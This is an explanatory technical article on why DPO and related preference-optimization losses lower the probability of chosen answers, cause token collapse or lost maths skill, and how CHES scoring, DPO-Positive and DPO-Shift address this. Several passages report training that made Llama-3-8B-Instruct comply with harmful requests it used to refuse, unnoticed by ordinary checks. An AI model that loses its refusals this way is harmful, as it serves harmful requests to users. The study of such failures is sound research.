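# Why Offline Preference Optimization Catastrophically Degrades Some Base Models but Not Others

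## How offline preference training works and how it can damage a model

Offline preference optimization methods fine-tune language models on a fixed set of answer pairs, where a person or another model has marked the better answer in each pair. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers use these methods late in training to make a model's answers more helpful or to teach it to refuse harmful requests. The methods take little compute because they need no separate reward model and the language model generates no text during training. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 among the 2025 models trained with DPO or a close variant.

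The same recipe may improve one model and leave another repeating a single token, complying with requests it used to refuse, or failing at maths it could do before. The training loss can look normal in all of these cases, because the loss constrains the model much less than its derivation suggests.

### From next-token probabilities to preference pairs

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A neural network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state. A matrix with one row per token turns that vector into one number per token, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

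$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, x the prompt, y the response and |y| its length in tokens. Natural-log probabilities are measured in nats, and a fall of 1 nat divides a probability by about 2.7. A 100-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of about 37% has a log-probability of −100, which is a probability of around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A good answer can easily have a log-probability this low, so the change during training is more informative than the value itself.

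Pretraining teaches a model to predict large amounts of text. The resulting pretrained model can continue documents but has not been taught to answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers by raising the probability of their tokens. Preference training usually comes next. Each item in its data contains a prompt, a chosen response (the one marked better) and a rejected response (the one marked worse). In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues described in 2023, the SFT model writes both responses and people pick the better one. In practice, developers often reuse public datasets whose responses came from other models. These pairs are off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not write them.

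### The DPO and SimPO losses

DPO began as a shortcut through an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method first trains a second model to predict a reward r(x, y), a number for how much people would like response y. It then tunes the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, normally the checkpoint from which preference training starts:

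$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the model in training would write, of the log of its probability divided by the reference model's. The constant beta sets the price of that distance. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

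In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by an amount that grows with the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that they again sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation backwards. If a reward determines a best model, then a model implies a reward, namely β log(π/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. But in the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from a pair, with y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

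$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each log-ratio is the score of a response, and the expression in brackets is the margin, which is the chosen score minus the rejected score. Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset.

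Beta also sets how large a margin minimizes the loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if three in four raters prefer the chosen response, a perfectly optimized model would multiply the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by 3^(1/β). With a beta of 0.1, that is a factor of 59,049, or a margin of 11 nats. With a beta of 0.01, the margin is 110 nats. But most datasets record only one verdict per pair, and with a single verdict, no finite margin minimizes the loss. Training slows only because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The weight on each update is σ(−β × margin), which starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.12 when beta times the margin reaches 2, and to 0.007 when it reaches 5. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) also tried a version without this weighting and found that it could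 make the language model degenerate.

The reference model has a limited role in the loss. Its two log-probabilities never change during training, so for each pair they only add a constant to the margin. That constant sets the baseline for measuring change in the gap between the two responses, but it doesn't constrain either response's probability separately. The 2023 recipe uses the SFT model as the reference where one is available. Otherwise, it first fine-tunes a model on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the reference and whatever model wrote the data.

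Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference model altogether. Their score is length-normalized, meaning that it divides a response's log-probability by its number of tokens, and their loss asks the chosen response to win by a target margin, gamma (γ):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^{+}|}\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^{-}|}\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

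SimPO was designed to fix a mismatch in DPO, which scores a response by the ratio of the model's probability to a reference model's, although the model generates text using only its own probabilities. The recommended beta for SimPO is 2.0 to 2.5, while 0.1 is common for DPO. These values are not comparable because SimPO's beta multiplies a per-token average and DPO's multiplies a sum over the whole response. How far each loss pushes a model depends on this difference as well as on beta. SimPO has no term to hold the model near its starting point, so it relies on a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of large models. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warned that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss with a degenerate model.

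### Only the gap counts

Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −100 to both the chosen and rejected responses in a pair, and DPO is run with a beta of 0.1. At the start, the margin is 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. After some training, the chosen response has a log-probability of −110 and the rejected one −130. Their scores are −10 and −30, so the margin is 20 and the loss has fallen to −log σ(2) = 0.127. The loss improved even though the chosen response became about 22,000 times less likely, because the rejected one became about ten trillion times less likely.

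The table compares that outcome with two others. The values in the SimPO column are for two answers of 100 tokens each, with a beta of 2 and a gamma of 1.

| State of the model | Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | SimPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0.693 | 1.313 |
| Both answers less likely | −110 | −130 | 0.127 | 1.037 |
| Chosen more likely, rejected less | −90 | −110 | 0.127 | 1.037 |
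| Both answers all but gone | −300 | −320 | 0.127 | 1.037 |

Each loss has the same value in the last three rows. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities doesn't change the DPO loss. Once the margin is wide, the gradient is close to zero however probable the responses are, so the loss does almost nothing to restore the probability of a chosen response after it has fallen.

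DPO is derived from an objective that penalises moving away from the reference model, but the penalty can lose its effect when training on a real dataset. Guo and colleagues showed why by rewriting the DPO loss, averaged over all possible pairs, as a sum of two parts. One part moves probability towards favoured responses. The other ignores the preference labels and holds the model near its reference, but only if it covers every response the model could give. A real dataset has a few labelled responses per prompt. On those, the second part also depends only on the gap within each pair, so it no longer holds the model near its reference.

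*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a very small example, in which a prompt has three possible answers. The data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. If the reference model gives those two answers equal probability, the loss requires only that they stay equally likely. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both satisfy this, though the latter puts all the probability on an answer that never appears in the data. Real preference data are rarely so contradictory, but they cover a tiny part of what a model could write, and probabilities must sum to one. If the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses falls, responses outside the dataset must gain probability, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025)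 points out.

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. But the model uses the same weights for both, so when the responses are similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one can also lower that of the chosen one. Such drops are common in practice. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports them in Pythia-410M, a small open model, when DPO follows SFT on a standard set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Whether the model gets worse depends on which outputs gain the lost probability, and the loss curve doesn't show this.

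### Kinds of damage

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave this fall in probability its usual name, likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one. For example, users won't notice if a polite refusal loses probability to the same refusal in other words.

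Some displacement even accompanies improvement. When SFT has already trained the reference model on the chosen responses, they resemble its typical output, and their average score approximates a negative KL divergence. That quantity is never above zero, so almost any movement away from the reference model lowers it. In the 2024 experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, summary quality first rose as the chosen responses lost probability, and declined only after the loss passed a certain point. A downward drift in the chosen log-probability during training is therefore weak evidence of harm.

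In catastrophic displacement, the lost probability goes to much worse or opposite answers, such as complying with a request instead of refusing it. The model's text may remain fluent, and a reader who saw only its responses to harmless prompts would notice nothing wrong.

Generation collapse is much easier to see because one token or word family dominates whatever the model writes. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) separates it from diffuse degradation, in which the lost probability spreads thinly over many unlikely tokens and the model produces strings of unrelated words. Because the words differ, a standard count of repeated phrases can miss this problem entirely, so *ECHO* also measures how improbable the new model's samples are under the original model.

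A model can also lose a skill while its answers stay fluent and polite. Meng and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's finished chat model. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges answers to everyday instructions, rose from 26.0% to 40.3%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 68.69 to 49.81. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, hardly changed (67.06 to 66.88). Meng and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the training data, the settings, and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and testing. A format mismatch would mean that part of the drop came from how the model was tested, not from worse arithmetic.

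### What the usual measurements can show

The loss and the margin measure how well the model fits its training pairs, and little else. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. For DPO, neither the final loss nor how accurately the model's scores identified the better summary was closely related to how often GPT-4 rated the model's own summaries as better. Logging the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately is an easy improvement because it exposes displacement, but it doesn't show which responses gained probability.

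The term "ranking accuracy" is used for two different quantities. The first, also called reward accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher DPO score. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as how often training has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The second, ranking accuracy in the strict sense, is the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability. A pair can be correct by the first measure and wrong by the second. Suppose the reference model gives a chosen response a log-probability of −120 and a rejected one −90, and training moves them to −121 and −105. The chosen response has gained 14 nats relative to the rejected one, but its log-probability is still 16 nats lower. Chen and colleagues found that well-known chat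 models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, had strict ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets, and that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking in the reference model.

High ranking accuracy is no proof of health either, and some arithmetic shows why. To compute it, a program feeds the model the dataset's own responses and reads off the probabilities of their tokens. The model never has to write anything. Now imagine that one token, absent from both responses, takes 90% of the probability at every position. Every other token keeps a tenth of what it had, which costs 2.3 nats per token. Two 100-token answers at −100 and −120 drop to about −330 and −350. Their order is unchanged and so is the margin, while nine tokens in ten of anything the model writes will be the intruder. (With answers of unequal length the summed DPO margin would shift, since the longer answer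 loses more. The length-normalized margin would not.)

Li and colleagues observed something close to this when they trained Llama-2-7B, without prior SFT, to rank lists of responses to driving situations. The model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but nearly every text it generated was one repeated token. They also compared 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with AI-rated answers. The better a run ranked unseen responses, the less often an outside reward model scored its writing above the original model's (a rank correlation of −0.78). Two years earlier, Chen and colleagues had found a milder version of this pattern. Ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while a model is close to its reference, but become negatively correlated once it has moved far away.

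Reading samples reveals generation collapse immediately and, with some care, diffuse degradation. However, samples from everyday questions will not reveal lost refusals, and a judge who likes long, well-organized answers may reward a model that has become worse at arithmetic, as the AlpacaEval and GSM8K figures above suggest. Each benchmark measures a particular ability fairly directly but misses others, so a model with an unchanged MMLU score may still have become worse at maths or less safe.

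### "Base model" and fair comparisons

Researchers use "base model" to mean different things, which complicates the question of why some base models break and others do not. Li and colleagues use it for a model that has only been through pretraining. The "Base" setup of Meng and colleagues starts from Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B after SFT on UltraChat, a public set of about 200,000 conversations. Elsewhere the term can mean any checkpoint that preference training starts from, including a finished chat model. Two papers on "DPO from the Llama-3-8B base" may therefore start from checkpoints that differ by a whole stage of training. "Starting checkpoint" is a safer term when accompanied by a description of the training that checkpoint has already had.

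Even when the checkpoints are named, many published comparisons change several things at once. In their "Instruct" setup, Meng and colleagues started from finished chat models and also replaced the data. Each model wrote five responses per prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst. The SimPO learning rate ranged from 3 × 10⁻⁷ for one starting checkpoint to 10⁻⁶ for another, and gamma ranged from 0.3 to 1.6. These choices were sound for their purpose of comparing losses with each at its best, but the results cannot show that one model is more fragile than another, because any difference in outcome could come from the data or the settings.

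A fair test of fragility keeps the preference data, the loss and its beta, the learning rate and the number of training steps the same, and varies only the starting checkpoint. The number of steps is easy to overlook. In the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues, runs with a weak pull towards the reference model did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse, so two models measured at different points in training could appear to differ in fragility even if they don't.

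Holding the training setup fixed across models has its own drawback, because a learning rate that suits one model may be too high for another. Meng and colleagues found careful tuning crucial for every method they tried. A comparison under one fixed recipe shows which models tolerate that recipe, but a model that does badly under it may still do well when tuned separately. Using the same preference pairs doesn't fully equalize the data either, since the pairs may contain answers that one model would readily write and another almost never would.

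## Nearly identical answers: maths pairs and one-word tests

Suppose a dataset pairs a correct maths solution with a copy in which one number is wrong. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) found in *Smaug* that when two answers differ by only a few tokens, as here, DPO can make the chosen answer less likely as well as the rejected one. Razin and colleagues count *Smaug* among several papers in which DPO lowered scores on maths and reasoning tests, and they explain why maths is vulnerable. An everyday question has many acceptable answers, so probability that leaves one of them may well go to another, but a maths problem has so few correct answers that the probability almost always goes to a wrong one.

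*Smaug* also introduced a repair called DPO-Positive. It adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form given by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,m-\lambda\max\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}\Big)\right)$$

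where m is the DPO margin and λ sets the size of the penalty. As long as the chosen response keeps at least its original probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. In the earlier example, where the chosen response lost 10 nats and the rejected one 30, the DPO loss was a comfortable 0.127. With a λ of 1, the penalty takes the expression inside σ from 2 down to −8, and the loss jumps to 8.0. Each update then pushes the chosen response up eleven times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down.

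The penalty works as designed. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to summarize Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected summaries tended to fall under DPO, while those of the chosen summaries rose steadily under DPO-Positive. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) suggests that the Polish language model's developers settled on DPO-Positive after trying several methods. But a pretrained model can still collapse into repeated tokens under DPO-Positive.

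### One prompt and one word

Besides small differences between answers, early explanations for displacement included limited model capacity, interference between training examples, and the SFT stage that usually comes first. Razin and colleagues tested these in an experiment with one prompt and single-token answers.

Each prompt gave a statement about whether the ends justify the means and asked whether the model would say it. Razin and colleagues gave OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B a short round of SFT on 1,000 such prompts with one-word answers. They then ran DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt, with a beta of 0.1. They did this ten times for each pair of words and dropped any run in which the loss rose at some step, so unstable training can't explain the results. A second set of experiments skipped the SFT.

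The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs.

| Model | Training pair | After SFT | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | 0.86 → 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | 0.46 → 0.36 |
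| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | 0.94 → 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.99 → 0.00 |

These figures measure the worst stretch of each run, not the change from start to finish. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" after SFT, "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability on average by the fifth step, and it was among the three biggest gainers in all eight remaining runs. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to " no", with a leading space, and by step 100 " no" and " No" shared most of it. A tokenizer treats these as different tokens from "No", but they mean the same thing, so OLMo-1B swung to the opposite answer only briefly.

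Gemma-2B's dip was milder. "No" ended 0.84 above its starting probability, and words of agreement were among those that gained the most probability in only a few of the ten runs. For Llama-3-8B, training on "Yes" over "No" moved nearly all the probability to lower-case "yes", which is harmless. With "Sure" over "Yes", "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each among the early gainers in one run of five. "Sure" later recovered.

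The first steps on a prompt are probably a better guide to ordinary preference training than the hundredth, even if the harm eventually corrects itself, because the model sees each pair only once or a few times.

The falls also occur without SFT, so SFT is not a necessary cause, but it does change which model is most affected. OLMo-1B had the worst result on "No" over "Never" after SFT. Without SFT it lost little, and no opposite word stood out among the words that gained probability. Gemma-2B showed the reverse pattern on "Yes" over "No", falling to 0.28 without SFT but only to 0.77 with it. Without SFT, "Yes" was also among the words that gained the most probability early in Gemma-2B's training in seven of ten runs on "No" over "Never". Each figure averages at most ten runs, which makes small differences unreliable, but these differences are not small. Whether a model such as Gemma-2B is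 more robust than OLMo-1B therefore depends on whether they have been through SFT.

The loss function also matters. Razin and colleagues repeated the post-SFT tests using IPO, a related method that aims for a fixed margin, and a lower learning rate. The probability of "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B but hardly changed in Gemma-2B (0.62 to 0.59).

### Why the chosen answer falls too

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise that log-probability fastest. Its length measures how fast. A DPO update moves the weights along the chosen response's gradient, g⁺, minus the rejected response's gradient, g⁻. Yuan and colleagues worked out what one small update does to each response:

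$$\Delta\log\pi(y^{+}\mid x)\approx C\left(\|g^{+}\|^{2}-\langle g^{+},g^{-}\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^{-}\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g^{+},g^{-}\rangle-\|g^{-}\|^{2}\right)$$

C is a positive number that combines the learning rate, beta and the weight that DPO gives the pair. The term in angle brackets is the inner product, or overlap, of the two gradients. It is positive when a change that raises the probability of one response also raises that of the other. The change in each response's log-probability therefore depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same difference for the probability itself, multiplied by the response's current probability.

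Suppose the chosen gradient has a squared length of 4, the rejected gradient has a squared length of 9, and the overlap is 5. Leaving out C, the chosen response's log-probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one's by 5 − 9 = −4. Both responses become less likely, but the margin grows by 3, so the loss falls.

With an overlap below 4, the chosen response would have risen and the rejected one fallen, as intended. If the squared lengths were swapped, with 9 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, both would rise, by 4 and 1 respectively, which is also a failure if training was meant to suppress the rejected answer. The margin grows in all these cases because its change is the squared length of the difference between the gradients, which can't be negative. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer, which would explain why both responses so often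 fall together.

For maths pairs, the damage comes from the tokens that the two answers share. Yuan and colleagues analysed two answers that differ by one token in the middle, using a simplified model in which training adjusts next-token probabilities directly. To first order, the probabilities of the shared tokens before the difference don't change, the correct token becomes more likely, and every shared token after it in the chosen answer becomes less likely. Both answers continue with the same words in nearly the same context, so lowering the probability of those words after the wrong token also lowers it after the correct one. The total fall is larger when the shared ending is longer. The result assumes, as *Smaug* does, that the shared words are at least as likely after the correct token as after the wrong one.

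Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 small, a very small older model, by having it label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer's probability rose when the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", fell when both continued with "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". They compared the gradients token by token and found a negative overlap between "positive" and "negative" but a strongly positive overlap between the identical words.

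This supports the account, but the formula doesn't fit every result. In the tests with shared endings, the overlap never exceeded the chosen gradient's squared length, so the chosen answer's probability should have risen. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The formula explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts when the effect begins.

### How "Yes" can gain from a lesson about "No" and "Never"

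One-word answers have no shared ending, so a shared ending can't explain the one-prompt experiment. The theory of Yuan and colleagues predicts that the chosen word will gain probability in the one-token case. This is compatible with the experiment because the theory holds the hidden state fixed and trains only the output matrix. Razin and colleagues prove that under this restriction, with a single prompt and one-token answers, the chosen token can never lose probability. In a real model the hidden state also changes, which can lower the chosen token's probability.

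Each token has an output vector, which is its row in the output matrix. The token's score before the softmax is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. A DPO update on a one-token pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary, including those in neither answer. Scores rise most for tokens whose output vectors have the largest inner product with that chosen-minus-rejected difference.

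In a toy example, the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (2, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 2) for "Yes". The first number represents negation, which "No" and "Never" share, so subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, 2). Moving the hidden state by that amount raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. If the probabilities were 0.85 for "No", 0.01 for "Never" and 0.14 for "Yes" before the move, the softmax then gives "No" about 0.45 and "Yes" about 0.55. "Yes" is now the most likely answer, even though the model was trained only to prefer "No" to "Never".

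Razin and colleagues split the difference between each pair's output vectors in the real models into a part parallel to the chosen word's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger for every model and word pair they listed. For "No" and "Never", the parallel and perpendicular lengths were 1.62 and 2.26 in OLMo-1B, but 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma-2B, so the same two words produce quite different updates in the two models. These lengths alone don't predict the damage, because Gemma-2B had the more extreme split but the smaller fall in the chosen word's probability. The full formula also depends on the current probability of every other token and on the length of the hidden state, and the hidden-state term pushes the chosen token upwards.

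Theories that treat each response separately don't explain this effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) relates the change in a response's probability to the gap between its actual win rate in comparisons and the win rate implied by the model. A response can therefore lose probability because its implied win rate is too high. But under that theory, a response that never appears in the data gets no update, whereas "Yes" gained probability in the runs on "No" and "Never" without being in the training pair.

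### The CHES score

With longer answers, the hidden states at every position matter. Razin and colleagues condensed their effect into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^{+},y^{-})=\langle H^{+},H^{-}\rangle-\|H^{+}\|^{2}$$

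A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's log-probability. The score is an overlap minus a squared length, which has the same form as gradient entanglement with the sign reversed, but it uses hidden states in place of gradients. Computing it requires running the model only once over the dataset, without training.

The score omits much of the exact expression. In the full theory, each inner product between two hidden states has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that, on average, more than 69% of these coefficients were positive. For the score, they set every coefficient to one and left out the effect of the output vectors.

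Two identical answers have a CHES score of zero, and training on them with DPO does not change the model. A pair scores high when the rejected answer's summed hidden state points in the same direction as the chosen answer's and has a larger magnitude. Two answers can meet this condition while sharing few words, so counting the edits between them is a poor substitute for the CHES score.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues computed it for 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and for the human comparisons in AlpacaFarm. For each model they ranked the pairs by score, took 512 pairs around each of five points from lowest to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. They describe no SFT stage for these runs. On UltraFeedback, for every model shown, the higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, and in the lowest group it rose. There was no such pattern when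 groups were picked by edit distance, the explanation from *Smaug*, or by the similarity of the final hidden states. In nearly all of those groups the chosen responses gained probability. Small edits can cause displacement in controlled cases, but edit distance doesn't identify the harmful pairs in an ordinary dataset.

The score put the five groups in the right order, which is good evidence that it ranks pairs well, but this doesn't show where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for that too, but found it hard to say in general which kinds of response would gain probability. A high score therefore indicates a risk of displacement, but that displacement may be benign.

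The plain score also depends on answer length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so extra tokens in the rejected answer usually raise the score. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a chosen answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 15,000 − 10,000 = 5,000. Swapping the lengths would give 15,000 − 22,500 = −7,500. Filtering by this score would therefore mostly remove pairs with long rejected answers. A length-normalized version averages the hidden states instead of summing them, which gives zero in both cases. Razin and colleagues used that version to clean the refusal data that had made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests.

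### One pair, different checkpoints

A CHES score depends on both the pair and the model. Each checkpoint turns the same text into different hidden states, so a pair can be safe for one checkpoint and harmful for another. Scores also change as training changes a model's hidden states. A list of "bad pairs" computed with one model may therefore be wrong for the next.

This gives a possible reason why the same data can damage some models and not others, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing scores across checkpoints. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs within each model. Comparing raw scores between models would be unsafe, because the score grows with the square of the hidden states' length and some models have much longer hidden states than others. A fairer test would correct for that length, score one dataset with several checkpoints, and check whether the checkpoints with higher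 scores lose more under identical training. A good place to start would be one model before and after SFT, because SFT changed the one-word results so much.

The theory behind the score also limits what the score can reveal about fragile models. It treats every hidden state as a free parameter that training can move directly, but in a real network hidden states come from shared weights, so changing one changes many others. The theory also describes the change at a single moment under a very small learning rate, and it leaves out the network's architecture. Razin and colleagues list the last two points as limitations. If one model family is more fragile because of how its layers are built, the theory can't account for that.

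### Reducing the push on the rejected answer

If the chosen answer falls because of the push against the rejected one, a weaker push should help. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's score by a factor f, usually slightly below one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-f\,\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

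In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an overlap of 5, a factor of 0.75 changes the chosen response's log-probability by 4 − 3.75 = 0.25 and the rejected one's by 5 − 6.75 = −1.75. The chosen response now becomes more likely, but the margin grows by 2 instead of 3. At a factor of 0.5, both responses become more likely and the margin grows by only 1. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Compared with DPO, one update with factor f changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to (1 − f) times the average overlap, so the method helps only if the overlap is positive on average.

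For Llama 3-8B after SFT on UltraChat, the measured overlap was positive in 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. A DPO update on a single pair would make the chosen answer less likely only if the overlap also exceeded the chosen gradient's squared length, which may be true of fewer pairs. In about 18% of pairs, the overlap exceeded the rejected gradient's squared length, so an update on one of those pairs alone would have made the rejected answer more likely.

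The factor also changes how the loss responds when both answers become less probable. The table compares three states that have the same DPO loss, using the same log-probabilities as the earlier table of losses. The last three columns give the value in square brackets in the loss, and a higher value means a lower loss.

| State of the model | Chosen and rejected scores | DPO | f = 0.95 | f = 1.05 |
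|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen more likely, rejected less | +10, −10 | 20 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| Both answers less likely | −10, −30 | 20 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Both answers all but gone | −200, −220 | 20 | 9 | 31 |

With a factor below one, the healthiest state has the lowest loss. With a factor above one, the model can reduce its loss by making both answers ever less likely. Ordinary DPO uses a factor of exactly one, which is the boundary. Yang and colleagues tried a factor of 1.05 on Llama 3-8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

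A smaller factor brought modest benefits. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions graded by GPT-4o, Llama 3-8B scored 5.64 after SFT, 6.51 after DPO and 6.74 with a fixed factor of 0.9, but only 6.12 with a factor of 0.5. For Qwen 2-7B, no fixed factor beat DPO's 6.88, though a factor that rose gradually from 0.95 to 1 reached 7.04. The effect on the likelihood of the chosen answers was much larger. Llama 3-8B's perplexity on unseen chosen responses was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 with a factor of 0.95, a difference of about 1.4 nats per token. DPO-Shift therefore removed most of the displacement but changed the benchmark score by only a few tenths of a point, which suggests that most of the displacement in this setup was benign.

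Yang and colleagues also reported that DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when the factor was close to one. But the judge graded partly on closeness to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method designed to keep chosen answers likely.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for penalties that could replace the KL penalty in the objective behind DPO, still give a usable loss, and resist displacement.

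### Whether to remove similar pairs

The CHES results suggest choosing pairs whose answers are clearly distinct. *DCRM* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its measure of pair quality is high when the chosen answer is much better than the rejected one but the two are otherwise close, with few edits between them and similar probabilities under the reference model. The reasoning is that a model learns the intended difference more cleanly when the pair has few incidental ones.

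Both can be right, because they measure different things. Edit distance did not track displacement in the tests by Razin and colleagues, so a pair can be close by *DCRM*'s measure without having a high CHES score. Their purposes also differ, since the CHES score predicts whether the chosen answer will lose probability, while *DCRM* is about what the model learns from the contrast. A maths pair with one wrong number is attractive for teaching the model through contrast, but it risks lowering the chosen answer's probability.

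Filtering can also discard useful pairs and add computing time. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied CHES filtering to UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3-8B after SFT. Before preference training, the model scored 3.73 and 10.19 on two measures of alignment. It scored 6.16 and 11.93 with a selected proportion of 50%, and 8.13 and 13.91 with 90%. If the proportion refers to the pairs kept, the stricter filter removed many pairs from which the model could have learned. Computing the CHES scores took 50 minutes, whereas sorting pairs by the ratings already in the dataset took no extra time. The paper argues for keeping difficult pairs and changing how the model trains on them.

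## Refusal training that made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply

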